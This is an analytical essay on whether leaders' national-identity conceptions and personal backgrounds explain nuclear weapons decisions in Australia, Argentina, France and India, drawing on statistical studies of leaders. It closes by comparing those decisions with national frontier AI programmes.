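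The rarity of the type matters. Suppose, for illustration, that Hymans had measured forty leaders. If he had drawn two names at random, the chance that both came from the group of five would be 1 in 78, so two deciders who both belonged to that group would be an impressive match. But the calculation works only if Hymans identified the right deciders, and did so without regard to their type. In France and India, it is far from obvious who the deciders were.

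Speeches are also imperfect evidence of what a leader believes. Staff often write them, and a prime minister may sound prouder before an election, or less afraid while negotiating with a rival. Counting words carefully doesn't correct for this, but using many speeches may help if the leader's view of the nation is as stable as Hymans assumes.

Hymans measured the leaders twice. His 574-page dissertation devoted four chapters to the measurements, with rules so elaborate that readers could interpret the results in different ways. For the book he devised a much simpler scheme and started again almost from scratch. The two sets of results differed mostly in minor ways, which is reassuring, but he designed the second scheme knowing what each leader had done about the bomb. The best check would be for someone who knew nothing of the nuclear history to apply the rules.

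### Australia: the same threat, different prime ministers

Robert Menzies, prime minister from 1949 to 1966, feared Communist China and did not believe that Australia could defend itself alone. Hymans (2000) recounts in *Isotopes and Identity* that in 1950 Menzies agreed, without consulting his cabinet, to let Britain test atomic bombs on Australian territory. He asked for nothing in return, not even the data needed to judge the effects on people's health. Hymans thinks Menzies was trying to bind Britain to Australia's defence.

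Menzies asked more of Britain when reports about China were more alarming. On 6 June 1961 Australia's military chiefs warned that China might explode a bomb by the end of the year. A week later the cabinet backed Menzies in making Australian support for a test ban conditional on Britain recognising an obligation to provide Australia with a nuclear capability if it ever needed one. By 1963 the chiefs thought the danger less immediate, and Australia signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty without asking for anything. A structural explanation would predict this pattern, but it less easily explains why Menzies, even when most alarmed, wanted a promise of British weapons rather than an Australian bomb.

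China tested its first bomb in October 1964, but Australian policy hardly changed. The government considered an independent nuclear capability in 1965 but put off acting. In 1966 Menzies' successor, Harold Holt, rejected a nuclear power plant that Philip Baxter, the head of Australia's Atomic Energy Commission, had promoted largely for its value to a weapons programme. Menzies and Holt instead tried to tie the United States to Australia. Menzies sent troops to Vietnam, and Holt agreed to host parts of the American nuclear defence system, even though this probably put Australia on the Soviet target list.

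In December 1967, Holt died in a swimming accident and the governing parties chose Gorton to replace him. This comes close to a natural experiment, in which chance changes the suspected cause while other conditions stay the same. China had already had the bomb for three years, and Gorton had told the Senate back in 1957 that Australia needed its own nuclear weapons. His colleagues didn't choose him for that view; Hymans says they wanted something new after almost twenty years in power.

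However, other changes around the same time might have led any prime minister to start thinking about a bomb. The war in Vietnam was going badly, Britain was cutting its forces in Asia, and in 1969 President Richard Nixon told America's allies to carry more of their own defence. William McMahon's behaviour counts against this explanation. As Gorton's foreign minister he faced the same events, yet he privately asked Nixon to press Australia to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

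The disagreement surfaced at a meeting of the government's Defence Committee in March 1968. James Plimsoll, the top official at External Affairs, wanted Australia to sign the treaty. He argued that it would restrain Indonesia and please the Americans, and that Australia could not build a credible nuclear force anyway. Baxter and Gorton's principal secretary, C.L.S. Hewitt, replied that Australia could build one, and Hewitt also objected to admitting foreign inspectors. Both sides were considering the same neighbours and disagreed mainly about what Australia was capable of.

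Officials and scientists then worked out what a bomb would cost:

- A reactor programme producing enough plutonium for 30 fission bombs a year would cost A$144 million and take seven to ten years at most.
- An enrichment programme producing enough uranium-235 to set off at least 10 hydrogen bombs a year would cost A$184 million and take about as long.

A group at the Australian National University also studied the technical, political and strategic sides of the question. All this work does not fit well with Hymans' prediction that oppositional nationalists choose the bomb without serious study. Hymans could answer that Gorton had made up his mind long before.

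Gorton and Baxter knew that most of the government was against them, so they presented the project as economic development. In October 1969 Gorton announced a 500-megawatt nuclear power station at Jervis Bay, south of Sydney. Baxter favoured a Canadian reactor because it was the most useful design for making bombs, but he could not say so openly. His own commission's scientists preferred a British design in which, one of them said, nobody in their right mind would try to make plutonium. In February 1970 Gorton compromised by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty without ratifying it. He lost power in March 1971, and McMahon shelved the reactor. Gorton did not admit until 1999 that the reactor could have been used to make a bomb.

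Hymans says that Gorton wanted a bomb but lacked the control over his government to get one. This fits the theory's conditions, but Hymans would also have counted success in the theory's favour, so the outcome is little use as a test and Gorton's preferences are better evidence.

The Labor prime minister Gough Whitlam, elected in December 1972, was proud of Australia but did not fear China. He ratified the treaty within weeks, cancelled the reactor for good and removed Baxter from his advisory posts. He also supported research on uranium enrichment and led a diplomatic campaign against French nuclear tests in the Pacific, while barely criticising China's. Hymans expects this behaviour from a sportsmanlike nationalist, but his explanation for it has changed. In 2000 he thought such leaders refuse the bomb for "hard security reasons", but by 2006 he argued that nobody could calculate whether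 a bomb would make a country safer.

Menzies, Holt and McMahon are good evidence that fear alone is not enough. But Hymans added pride to his theory to account for Gorton, so the combination of fear and pride has to be tested on the other countries.

After Australia, Hymans went to India in November 1998, France in January 1999 and Argentina in July. He had already spent a month in France and Britain, and he knew that India had tested a bomb. Argentina is the cleanest test of the four because he studied it last and turned out to be wrong about what had happened there.

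### Argentina: a programme without a bomb

Argentina refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tried to master every stage of producing nuclear fuel. Most experts assumed that the military government of 1976 to 1983 had wanted a weapon, and Hymans arrived in Buenos Aires expecting to confirm it. After one interview, a senior nuclear official took him home and brought up a box of secret papers from the basement, including minutes of high-level meetings, detailed budgets and blueprints of nuclear plants. These documents led him to conclude that Argentina had never pursued the bomb.

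His chapter on Argentina, *Argentina's nuclear ambition*, attributes the country's nuclear policies to sportsmanlike nationalism. Argentine presidents wanted the technology and resented a treaty that denied it to them, but they thought a bomb would make no strategic sense. American pressure made them more eager to acquire whatever Washington tried to withhold.

This supports the claim that pride without fear leads to technological autonomy but not to a weapon. It is much weaker evidence that individual leaders matter. Hymans writes that many successive presidents, from different parties and from both civilian and military regimes, held the same view, and that much of the state and society shared it. If so, replacing one president with another would have changed little, and a national consensus explains the outcome as well as any leader's conception does.

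Some specialists also suspect that Argentina may have had a weapons programme. The Argentine diplomat Julio Carasales had argued, like Hymans, that his country's aims were always peaceful. A letter to the Nonproliferation Review, *Argentina and the Bomb* (2000), agrees that no decree ordering nuclear weapons ever existed but says it "stretches credulity" to infer that there was no programme. American intelligence expressed "great uncertainty" about Argentine intentions in an estimate written after the Falklands war of 1982, according to the University of Maryland's digital archive.

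The historian Diego Hurtado supports Hymans. In *Semi-periphery and capital-intensive advanced technologies*, he argues that the United States used fear of proliferation to protect a nuclear market controlled by a few exporting countries, and that the press and some social scientists helped give Argentina its reputation. This would explain why so many people believed in an Argentine bomb. It doesn't by itself show what the generals wanted, although Hymans cites a later book by Hurtado as confirming his own conclusion.

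What happened next also supports Hymans's theory. Late in 1983, a month before civilian rule returned, the military government announced that it had a uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia. Americas Quarterly (2015) reports that in early 1984 Brazil informally proposed a joint declaration renouncing nuclear tests. Argentina agreed, and soon proposed that the two countries inspect each other's facilities. Neighbours who truly feared each other would probably have taken longer. But the new president, Raúl Alfonsín, also worried that an arms race would use up money he needed for the transition to democracy, and that would have given any president in his position a good reason to cooperate.

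### France: who decided, and when?

France exploded its first atomic bomb on 13 February 1960. President Charles de Gaulle said the country was "stronger and prouder" that morning, and people have associated the French bomb with him ever since, according to *The struggle over the bomb in the French Fourth Republic*. But de Gaulle inherited the project. In April 1958, before he returned to power, Prime Minister Félix Gaillard signed an order to test a bomb in 1960. Hymans dates the decision to 1954, under Mendès France, who governed for less than eight months.

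In Hymans' account, Germany was the rival that mattered to France. He had at first misunderstood the dispute in Paris. Until the mid-1950s, politicians who wanted a bomb and those who trusted in European integration feared Germany about equally, but they disagreed about whether France could stand up to it alone. This supports the theory, because Hymans had added pride to explain the first country he studied and then found the same pattern in France. The focus on Germany also counts against explaining the decision simply by threat, since the strongest power France faced was the Soviet Union.

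Other historians see less fear in the French decision. Vaïsse (1992), in *Le choix atomique de la France (1945-1958)*, concludes that competition among allies mattered more than any enemy threat. *The French Fourth Republic's Decision to Build a Bomb*, a Stanford thesis, examines four moments between 1952 and 1958 when the French publicly discussed military uses of atomic energy, and finds that prestige was necessary throughout. If prestige and rivalry with allies were the main motives, the French were proud but not very afraid. Under Hymans' theory, a leader who feels this way should want an advanced nuclear industry but not the bomb. Hymans might reply that Germany was both an old enemy and a new ally in 1954, so it was hard to tell competing with it from fearing it.

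The choice of date is a bigger problem. Vaïsse thinks the French decision became clearer only after the Suez crisis of 1956, when American pressure forced Britain and France to withdraw from Egypt. One French politician told Hymans that in early 1955 he had hidden money for the secret weapons programme from parliament by putting it in the navy's budget. Work was therefore under way soon after Mendès France is supposed to have decided, but it depended on other people, and several later governments could have stopped it.

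Potter and Mukhatzhanova's complaint that Hymans and Solingen overinterpret their evidence seems fair here. They also noted that Hymans and Solingen differ in how receptive they are to explanations with several causes. The French bomb seems to need such an explanation. Mendès France may have given the first clear order, but an account based only on him leaves out the prestige, the officials and the experience of Suez that kept the programme going. Hymans admits that his theory doesn't predict every turn in the four countries' histories.

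### India: a quick decision after a long preparation

In May 1998, two months after Vajpayee became prime minister, India set off five nuclear explosions in the Rajasthan desert and declared itself a nuclear weapons state. *We have a big bomb now*, Hymans' chapter on India, attributes this mainly to Vajpayee's oppositional nationalism towards Pakistan. Earlier prime ministers had been sportsmanlike nationalists who cared more about India's place in the world beyond South Asia. China was far more powerful than Pakistan, so in India, as in France, the rival Hymans considers decisive was not the strongest one.

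Vajpayee had long wanted India to have a nuclear bomb. Oak (2026), in a brief for an Indian defence institute, traces this conviction back to his first election to parliament in 1957. In a debate in December 1964, two months after China's first test, Vajpayee asked the government to consider an Indian bomb with an open mind. He argued that if Japan had possessed nuclear weapons in 1945, the United States would have held back from using them. This supports Hymans' assumption that leaders arrive in office with settled views, but it weakens two of his other points. China, not Pakistan, prompted the speech. And the fact that Vajpayee later decided within weeks is poor evidence of a rush of emotion, because he had already wanted a bomb for forty years.

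It is also hard to separate Vajpayee from his party. In a commentary published by Smith College, Hymans describes how the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) campaigned to rewrite school textbooks to present Indian history as one long conflict between Hindus and Muslims. Another BJP leader might well have shared Vajpayee's view of Pakistan and ordered the same tests. The change of government would then explain the decision, and Vajpayee's own conception of the nation would add little to the explanation.

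India had been close to testing before he took office. In 1974 it had exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. Scroll.in reports that Prime Minister Narasimha Rao prepared further tests for 19 December 1995 and called them off a few days before. Rao told the American president, Bill Clinton, that India had no immediate plan to explode a bomb but was ready and able to. On 25 December he received a secret letter urging him to carry out two or three tests by early February, but he ordered the bomb taken out of its shaft.

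Rao belonged to the line of leaders whom Hymans regards as sportsmanlike nationalists. His decision to stop can be read as support for the theory, or as evidence against it, because he came within days of a test that, under the theory, he shouldn't have wanted. Either way, India must already have built a bomb if it could lower one into a test shaft. Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz, who study leaders and nuclear programmes statistically, date India's pursuit of the bomb from 1964, under Lal Bahadur Shastri. By their dating, Vajpayee completed an effort that others had begun more than thirty years earlier.

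Hymans defends dating India's decision to 1998 with a strict definition of a weapon. He counts an explosive device as a weapon only when it is part of a system that includes missiles or similar technology and people trained to use it, and he argues that no country gets that far without orders from the top. But he still dates the French and Indian decisions by different standards. For France, he counts the order that started the work, more than five years before the first test, while for India he counts the order to test and declare an arsenal, which came after decades of work. Counting the order that started the work in both cases might make Shastri or another of Vajpayee's predecessors the Indian decider, and counting the order to test in both might make Gaillard or de Gaulle the French one.

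The match between oppositional nationalists and decisions to build the bomb therefore depends heavily on when two decisions were made, and other scholars date them differently. There are so few decisions to explain that changing one of these dates would remove half of the theory's successes.

### From the bomb to war

Fear and pride might also explain other decisions whose results nobody can foresee. Van Orden (2018), in *The Foreign Policies of Revolutionary Leaders*, applied the theory to the finding that states that have recently had a revolution start more international conflicts. He reasoned that revolutionaries tend to believe their country stands for different values from its neighbours and is at least equal to them, a view close to oppositional nationalism.

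He studied four decisions: Saddam Hussein's attack on Iran, his part in starting the Gulf War, Fidel Castro's role in the Cuban missile crisis, and Kim Il-sung's role in the start of the Korean War. He compared each decision with the theory's prediction and then traced how the leader reached it. He found strong support for the theory in the two Iraqi cases and mixed support in the other two.

Saddam made both of the decisions that fit the theory well, so the strong support comes from one man. All four decisions also led to war or close to it. The study has no revolutionary leaders who kept the peace, so we can't tell whether such leaders felt less fear and pride than Saddam did. Van Orden calls his work a plausibility probe, a first check on whether an idea deserves a fuller test. He discusses the relation between fear and risk-taking among his model's limitations. It is a serious difficulty,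 because a frightened leader may avoid a gamble as easily as take one.

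## Whether leaders' backgrounds predict nuclear programmes

Other researchers have looked beyond Hymans's four countries and compared leaders worldwide since 1945. They measure life experience, such as whether a leader once took part in a rebellion or studied abroad, rather than national identity conceptions, which would require coding the speeches of more than a thousand people. They can therefore test whether it matters who leads a country, but not whether Hymans is right that fear and pride make the difference.

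### Former rebels

Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013), in *When Leaders Matter*, studied 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000. Their main analysis covers 6,949 leader-years (one leader observed in one year of office). Counting by leader is more precise than counting by country when power changes hands during a year. For example, India had three prime ministers in 1964, and Fuhrmann and Horowitz judge that only the last, Lal Bahadur Shastri, pursued a nuclear weapon.

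Their broad definition of a rebel covers anyone who, before taking office, took part in activities meant to overthrow the government of a state. Fidel Castro, who fought, and Jawaharlal Nehru, who did not use violence, both qualify. So do officers who staged coups and people who resisted a foreign occupier, as Charles de Gaulle did. Former rebels make up about 36 percent of the leader-years.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz expected former rebels to want the bomb for two reasons. Such leaders have fought for control of a country and know how easily a government can fall, so they value independence highly and distrust an ally's promise to defend them. They also tend to accept risks, and because their earlier gamble succeeded, they may underestimate what a nuclear programme will cost. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest, but do not test, that time spent as a rebel could be a source of oppositional nationalism,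 whose origins Hymans leaves unexplained.

Forty-one leaders in 16 countries pursued nuclear weapons, in about 3 percent of the leader-years studied, and 29 of these leaders were former rebels. In the 1980s, former rebels were pursuing the bomb in 8.42 percent of their leader-years and other leaders in 2.15 percent of theirs. The gap is wide, but a prediction that a former rebel was pursuing the bomb in a given year of that decade would still have been wrong more than nine times out of ten.

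The list of 41 overlaps only partly with Hymans's oppositional nationalists. It includes Pierre Mendès France but not John Gorton, who wanted an Australian bomb. Atal Behari Vajpayee is missing because Fuhrmann and Horowitz drop a country once it has built a weapon, and they date India's programme much earlier than Hymans does. No Argentine leader appears, which agrees with Hymans's account of that country. Fuhrmann and Horowitz point out that two of Argentina's military rulers, Jorge Videla and Leopoldo Galtieri, were former rebels, so leaving Argentina out weakened their result.

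Former rebels may differ from other leaders in many ways, so the raw gap could have other causes. To allow for this, Fuhrmann and Horowitz used logistic regression, a method that estimates how much one factor changes the odds of an outcome while the others stay the same. Their full model includes these other factors:

- how the leader came to power, whether the country had a recent civil war, and how democratic it was
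- how many neighbours it had, and whether it had a defence pact with a nuclear superpower
- its wealth, its dependence on trade, and its agreements to receive civilian nuclear help
- whether it had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In this model, a rebel past multiplies the odds of pursuing the bomb by about eight. An otherwise typical leader who has just taken office and was never a rebel has a 4 percent chance of pursuing it, or odds of 1 to 24. Multiplying by eight gives a former rebel odds of 1 to 3, or a 25 percent chance. Using the paper's more exact figures, the second probability is 6.42 times the first. *Rebel With A Bomb* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz 2015), a summary of the published version, puts the difference at five times.

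The model's estimates for particular countries deserve less trust. It estimates a 28 percent chance that West Germany would have a weapons programme in 1974 under Helmut Schmidt, who had never been a rebel, and a 76 percent chance if a former rebel had held his office. For Ukraine in 1994, when it was giving up the weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, the figures are 9 and 38 percent. No West German leader is among the 41. One country's restraint can't prove the estimate wrong, but 28 percent looks high for a government that relied on American protection.

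The most interesting result for a theory about leaders is that a pact with a nuclear-armed power seems to have discouraged leaders with no rebel past from seeking the bomb, but not former rebels. If so, the effect of an ally's protection depends on who leads the country, which a purely structural explanation would not predict. The result also resembles Hymans's expectation that an oppositional nationalist will accept an ally's protection and keep working on a national bomb.

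### Appetite for risk

Ellen Park looks at a wider range of experiences and treats them all as signs of how willing a leader is to take risks. Her policy brief for the University of California, *Is the Pursuit of Nukes Driven by Leaders or Systems?* (Park 2023), describes a "risk propensity index" that she applied to about 1,400 leaders in office between 1945 and 2000. The index has four parts: university subject, family poverty, military experience and international experience. Park includes university subject because other research links studying economics with caution.

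Leaders who had not studied economics, came from poor families, had served in the military, or had spent time abroad pursued nuclear weapons more often than leaders without those characteristics. Park reports that this holds when she controls for foreign threats and domestic politics. Her earlier dissertation, *Why Do Leaders Matter?*, drew on a planned dataset of about 1,700 leaders. It also considered age and included case studies of South Korea and India.

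None of the four parts measures an appetite for risk directly. A poor childhood may make a person bold or careful, and leaders who grew up poor are probably more common in poor countries, which face different dangers. The traits also overlap with those in other studies. Park's main example is South Korea's Park Chung-hee, who grew up poor and became a soldier. Fuhrmann and Horowitz also count him as a former rebel because he led a coup, so his case fits both explanations equally well.

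Park recommends that American intelligence agencies build profiles of current and potential leaders and use them to predict policy on new technologies, including AI and autonomous weapons. She has no data on AI to support this proposal. Her historical example is President Lyndon Johnson, who personally started and ended Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign against North Vietnam. Johnson was deciding how to use weapons his country already had, which is quite different from deciding whether to develop a technology. Park also accepts that nobody can understand leaders apart from their circumstances, and suggests adding those to the profiles.

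### Study abroad, and a warning about other technologies

A study from Osaka gives a reason to be careful with such proposals. In *Who Pursues the Bomb?*, Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues (2024) asked whether leaders who had gone to university in the West later sought weapons of mass destruction. They covered the same years, 1945 to 2000, but left out American and British leaders, because study in those countries was part of what they were testing, and French leaders, because of France's close relationships with both.

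| Where the leader studied | Pursuit of nuclear weapons | Pursuit of chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| A Western nuclear power | More likely | Less likely |
| Any Western country | Less likely | Less likely |

Matsuura and colleagues think that students learn from the society around them. Students in a Western nuclear power, such as the United States or Britain, see the security and standing that nuclear weapons bring and meet fewer people who consider them unthinkable. Students in other Western countries are more likely to absorb strong opposition to nuclear weapons. Opposition to chemical and biological weapons is strong throughout the West, so students absorb it in both groups of countries.

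The contrast between the two kinds of weapon helps to rule out the possibility that a foreign degree merely made leaders more competent at running large projects. If it did, those who studied in a nuclear power should have pursued both kinds more often. Colonial ties remain a possible explanation. Students from India and Pakistan often went to Britain because of those ties, and both countries had reasons to want a bomb whatever their leaders had learned there. Matsuura and colleagues account for neighbours, alliances, wealth and several other factors, but not for colonial history. Their example from India also fits the pattern poorly. Indira Gandhi studied at Oxford, but Shastri, whom Fuhrmann and Horowitz credit with starting the Indian programme, studied at home.

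If the result is sound, the same experience pushed leaders towards one type of weapon and away from another. Matsuura and colleagues conclude that researchers should not assume that explanations for the spread of nuclear weapons also apply to chemical and biological ones. They do not discuss AI, but their caution seems even more relevant to it, because nuclear weapons have more in common with chemical weapons than with AI. A former rebel who values independence might be keen on sovereign AI, or might have no interest in it because it offers no protection against invasion.

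Another problem is that all three studies cover the same years, when only a few dozen leaders pursued the bomb. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one as strong less than 5 percent of the time. Someone who tested twenty traits unrelated to nuclear policy would therefore expect about one to appear significant. This is less of a concern for Fuhrmann and Horowitz's main result than for most, since chance would produce one as strong less than 0.1 percent of the time. But as researchers test more traits on the same few dozen cases, we should expect some of their findings to be due to chance.

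### How would we know?

In *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2013), who spent decades studying how leaders perceive one another, questioned whether anyone could show that leaders matter. He reviewed American presidents since the Cold War and concluded that we can't clearly infer that the differences between them explain much of the course of American foreign policy. Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo, whom he mentored, summarise the essay alongside Gavin in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*.

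It is hard to know whether another leader would have made the same choice, because nobody can observe the same country in the same year under a different leader. Jervis had long been interested in such questions, including whether John F. Kennedy would have sent combat troops to Vietnam as Johnson did. Scholars try to answer them with careful comparisons and thought experiments, but he saw limits in even the best of these.

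Comparisons also run into the selection problem, since the conditions that bring a leader to power may themselves cause the policy. Suppose there are 1,000 leaders, 200 in countries under threat and 800 in safe ones, and that a rebel past has no effect on nuclear policy. In threatened countries 10 percent of all leaders seek the bomb, and in safe countries 1.25 percent do. If most leaders of threatened countries are former rebels because those countries have recently been at war, a rebel past can wrongly appear to make leaders seek the bomb.

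| | Former rebels | Former rebels who seek the bomb | Other leaders | Other leaders who seek the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened countries | 160 | 16 (10%) | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| Safe countries | 80 | 1 (1.25%) | 720 | 9 (1.25%) |
| All countries | 240 | 17 (7.1%) | 760 | 13 (1.7%) |

In a hypothetical example where a rebel past has no effect, former rebels still seek the bomb about four times as often as other leaders, which is close to the real gap in the 1980s. The gap would disappear if a researcher knew which countries were under threat and compared leaders separately within the threatened and unthreatened groups.

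Fuhrmann and Horowitz try to account for the threats a country faces, but threat is hard to measure. Their main model uses the number of neighbouring countries, by land and sea, which is a poor measure of whether any of them is hostile. They had a good reason to leave out military disputes. Former rebels start more of them, so disputes may result from having such a leader, and controlling for them could hide part of the leader's effect. In another version, they included disputes and long-standing rivalries, and former rebels were still more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

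They also compared leaders only with other leaders of the same country, which removes the influence of a country's fixed traits, such as its geography or colonial past. This discards every country that never pursued the bomb, leaving 621 of the 6,949 leader-years, but the effect of a rebel past remained strong. Next they sorted leader-years into 546 groups that were alike in wealth, neighbours, type of government, recent civil war and the way the leader took power, and kept only the groups that contained both former rebels and others. The result held again. It also held among leaders who came to power by regular means such as elections.

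Some leaders and countries are heavily represented in the data. Muammar Qaddafi pursued the bomb in every year from 1970 to 2000, so he accounts for 31 observations. When Fuhrmann and Horowitz counted each leader once, former rebels' odds of pursuing the bomb were about four times those of other leaders. This was half the earlier estimate but still statistically significant. France and Yugoslavia account for 14 of the 29 former rebels who pursued the bomb, and removing both countries did not change the conclusion.

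These checks make it unlikely that fixed differences between countries explain the whole pattern, but they are less able to rule out changing threats as an explanation. In France, for example, the German occupation turned a generation of politicians into resisters, and all seven French leaders on the list count as former rebels. The occupation also gave any French government of the 1950s a reason to fear Germany and distrust foreign promises. No French leader without a rebel past governed while the country was pursuing nuclear weapons, so statistics can't separate the effect of having resisted from the effect of having been occupied.

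### Studying attitudes instead of programmes

Researchers who study proliferation usually try to explain why a state did or did not pursue the bomb. The political scientist Jonas Schneider suggests explaining why an individual leader was for or against it instead. A state's behaviour also depends on ministers, scientists, officials and money, so a theory about a leader's thinking can be right about the leader and still fail to predict what the state does.

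Measuring leaders' attitudes instead of state behaviour would distinguish Australia's Gorton from William McMahon. They look the same in a dataset of behaviour because neither had a recognised weapons programme, but their attitudes would be coded as opposites. Measuring attitudes would also suit Hymans's theory, which covers only the leader's decision.

Evidence of leaders' attitudes from before they took office can help with the selection problem. Gorton called for Australian nuclear weapons in 1957 and Vajpayee argued for considering an Indian bomb in 1964, so neither man can have got the idea from the pressures of being prime minister. But these early statements don't explain why their parties later chose them, or show whether a danger that had shaped their views had also shaped everyone else's. Such evidence is also harder to collect than a list of programmes, because leaders who want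 a bomb often have good reason to hide their views, as Gorton did in office.

### Leaders who died in office

Two economists found a way to separate the effects of leaders from the effects of the circumstances that bring them to power. In *Leaders*, a lecture for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Olken uses American presidents to show why the two are hard to tell apart. Voters are more likely to remove a president when the economy is doing badly. If growth then recovers, as it often does after a bad year, the new president will seem to have caused the recovery.

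Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore looked only at leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of a heart attack or a plane crash has nothing to do with the state of the economy. They left out the 28 assassinated leaders because unrest may prompt an assassination. After further exclusions, mostly for missing data, they had 57 deaths between 1945 and 2000.

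For each leader's death, Jones and Olken compared the country's average growth in the five years before with the five years after. Because growth always varies, they tested whether it changed more around these deaths than it normally did in the same country. The spread of the changes was 31 percent larger than expected if leaders made no difference. They calculate that replacing an average leader with one who is better than about five-sixths of all leaders raises growth by roughly 1.5 percentage points a year.

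In Mozambique, one of the most dramatic cases, the economy shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died. In other countries growth fell after a leader died. Across all 57 deaths the average change was almost zero, as we would expect if some leaders were better than their successors and others worse.

They checked the method by pretending that each death had happened five or six years earlier, and found no unusual changes in growth at those dates. Earlier growth also did not predict when leaders would die. The leaders who died were about eight years older than the average leader in office, but were otherwise similar.

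This is the best available answer to one part of Jervis's question. Some leaders changed what happened to their countries in ways that the conditions that put them in power can't explain. The method can't identify which of a leader's qualities mattered, so it provides no evidence about rebels, risk-takers or oppositional nationalists. It also provides little evidence about any single leader, because growth in Mozambique, for example, might have changed for other reasons, and only the pattern across many deaths is good evidence.

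The effect came from autocracies, where the same improvement in leadership raised annual growth by about 2.1 percentage points. It was strongest in countries without political parties or a legislature. In democracies, Jones and Olken detected no effect on growth. Leaders could still make a large difference to sovereign AI in democracies such as Canada, Britain, India and Japan, because a prime minister has much more control over whether to fund a national model or buy shares in an AI company than over economic growth.

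The test also misses the influence of views that successive leaders share. If Argentina's presidents agreed about nuclear technology, the sudden death of one of them would not have changed nuclear policy, however much power each had. The test also works badly for rare events. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but they warn that wars may be too infrequent for their method to detect a change.

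Nuclear programmes are rarer still, and the few relevant deaths are hard to interpret. Nehru died in May 1964, and by Fuhrmann and Horowitz's dating Shastri began a weapons programme before the end of the year. The change of leader may not explain the new policy, because China exploded its first bomb that October and Nehru might have responded in the same way. A rebel past can't explain the difference between the two men either, since both had one. Shastri died in January 1966, and Indira Gandhi, on the same dating, let the effort lapse that year and revived it in 1972. In North Korea the programme continued when Kim Il-sung died in 1994 and his son took over. Jones and Olken could rely on 57 deaths to even out coincidences like the Chinese test. Only 16 countries had a leader who pursued the bomb in those years, and few of those leaders died while doing so.

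## How far an AI drive resembles the decision to build the bomb

Scholars often compare AI with nuclear weapons, but mostly to work out how governments might control AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works of this kind and sorts them into four groups, none of which is about why leaders decide to build the technology. She also collects the usual objections to the comparison, which are that AI is software and hard to monitor, that private companies do most of the work, that it advances very fast, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because the differences show which ideas from nuclear governance won't work for AI.

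Hymans' theory explains a choice that a leader makes personally, at great risk, without being able to calculate the result. Only a few decisions about AI are like this.

### Payoff and cost

A government that pays for a computing centre or a modest national model can estimate much of what it will get. It knows roughly how many researchers will use the centre and what an American company would charge for the same service. Trying to match the best models in the world is more like deciding to build the bomb. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, says the case for trying depends on three disputed premises: that the best systems will give their owners a decisive advantage, that the United States will be an unreliable supplier, and that no other way of building AI will let latecomers catch up. Nobody can put firm odds on these premises, so a leader might well rely on a sense of what the nation is and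 can do.

An AI drive and a bomb programme have very different costs. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that a group of middle powers would need roughly US$500 billion over four years to build a true frontier model. He called this an educated guess and doubted that any treasury would happily pay its share. Brookings, an American think tank, cites an estimate that private investment in AI in the United States approached US$286 billion in 2025. The minimum for training a single model is much lower. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites a forecast that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models from 2027. Leicht's figure is higher because it includes the data centres, the staff and several years of keeping up.

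In the late 1960s, Australian officials estimated that a plutonium programme would cost A$144 million. That would be less than A$3 billion today even if prices had risen twentyfold, although missiles or aircraft to deliver the bombs would have cost more. Many middle-sized countries could afford a bomb, so whether they built one depended heavily on whether their leaders wanted it. If hardly any country can afford a frontier model, its leader's wishes will seldom decide whether it builds one.

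### No clear threshold

A country can show everyone that it has the bomb by testing one. AI has no comparable test, and anyone can use the word "frontier". According to Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026), the London company Cosine uses it for a model it will train on one public supercomputer, for work such as reviewing legal documents and checking for money laundering. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, counts four countries at the frontier: the United States, China, France and Canada. Yet BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Cohere has spent "orders of magnitude less" on training than some competitors. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts only two jurisdictions where developers build frontier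 models.

The threshold also moves. South Korea's national model project began in 2025, aiming for about 95 percent of the performance of leading models, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). In April 2026 the American company Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, and the government came to believe that the competition had changed completely. It now plans a separate frontier programme with 4.7 trillion won (about US$3.5 billion) of public money. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won would go to 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won to training data. Participating companies must match the government's investment, which would bring the total to around US$7 billion, or about a seventieth of Leicht's estimate.

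Whether South Korea is trying to reach the frontier therefore depends on the definition. Officials say they want both to compete with leading Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run, and to achieve leading performance. If a researcher counted an attempt only when the government promised to match the world's best models and spent at least US$12.5 billion a year, a tenth of what Leicht thinks necessary, South Korea's present plan would fall well short. But a spending rule could hide the overconfidence that Hymans expects of proud leaders, since an underfunded attempt may be a sign of pride. A researcher would do better to record the leader's aim and the spending separately.

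### Secrecy, reversal and control

Leaders who wanted the bomb could often hide the project. French politicians put money for it in the navy's budget, and John Gorton presented his project as a power station. Leaders usually announce AI programmes because they need private investors, electricity and votes in parliament. According to The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model* (2026), the country's frontier programme can start in March 2027 only if parliament approves the budget this December. Researchers therefore have more speeches to study, but leaders also have a reason to exaggerate in them.

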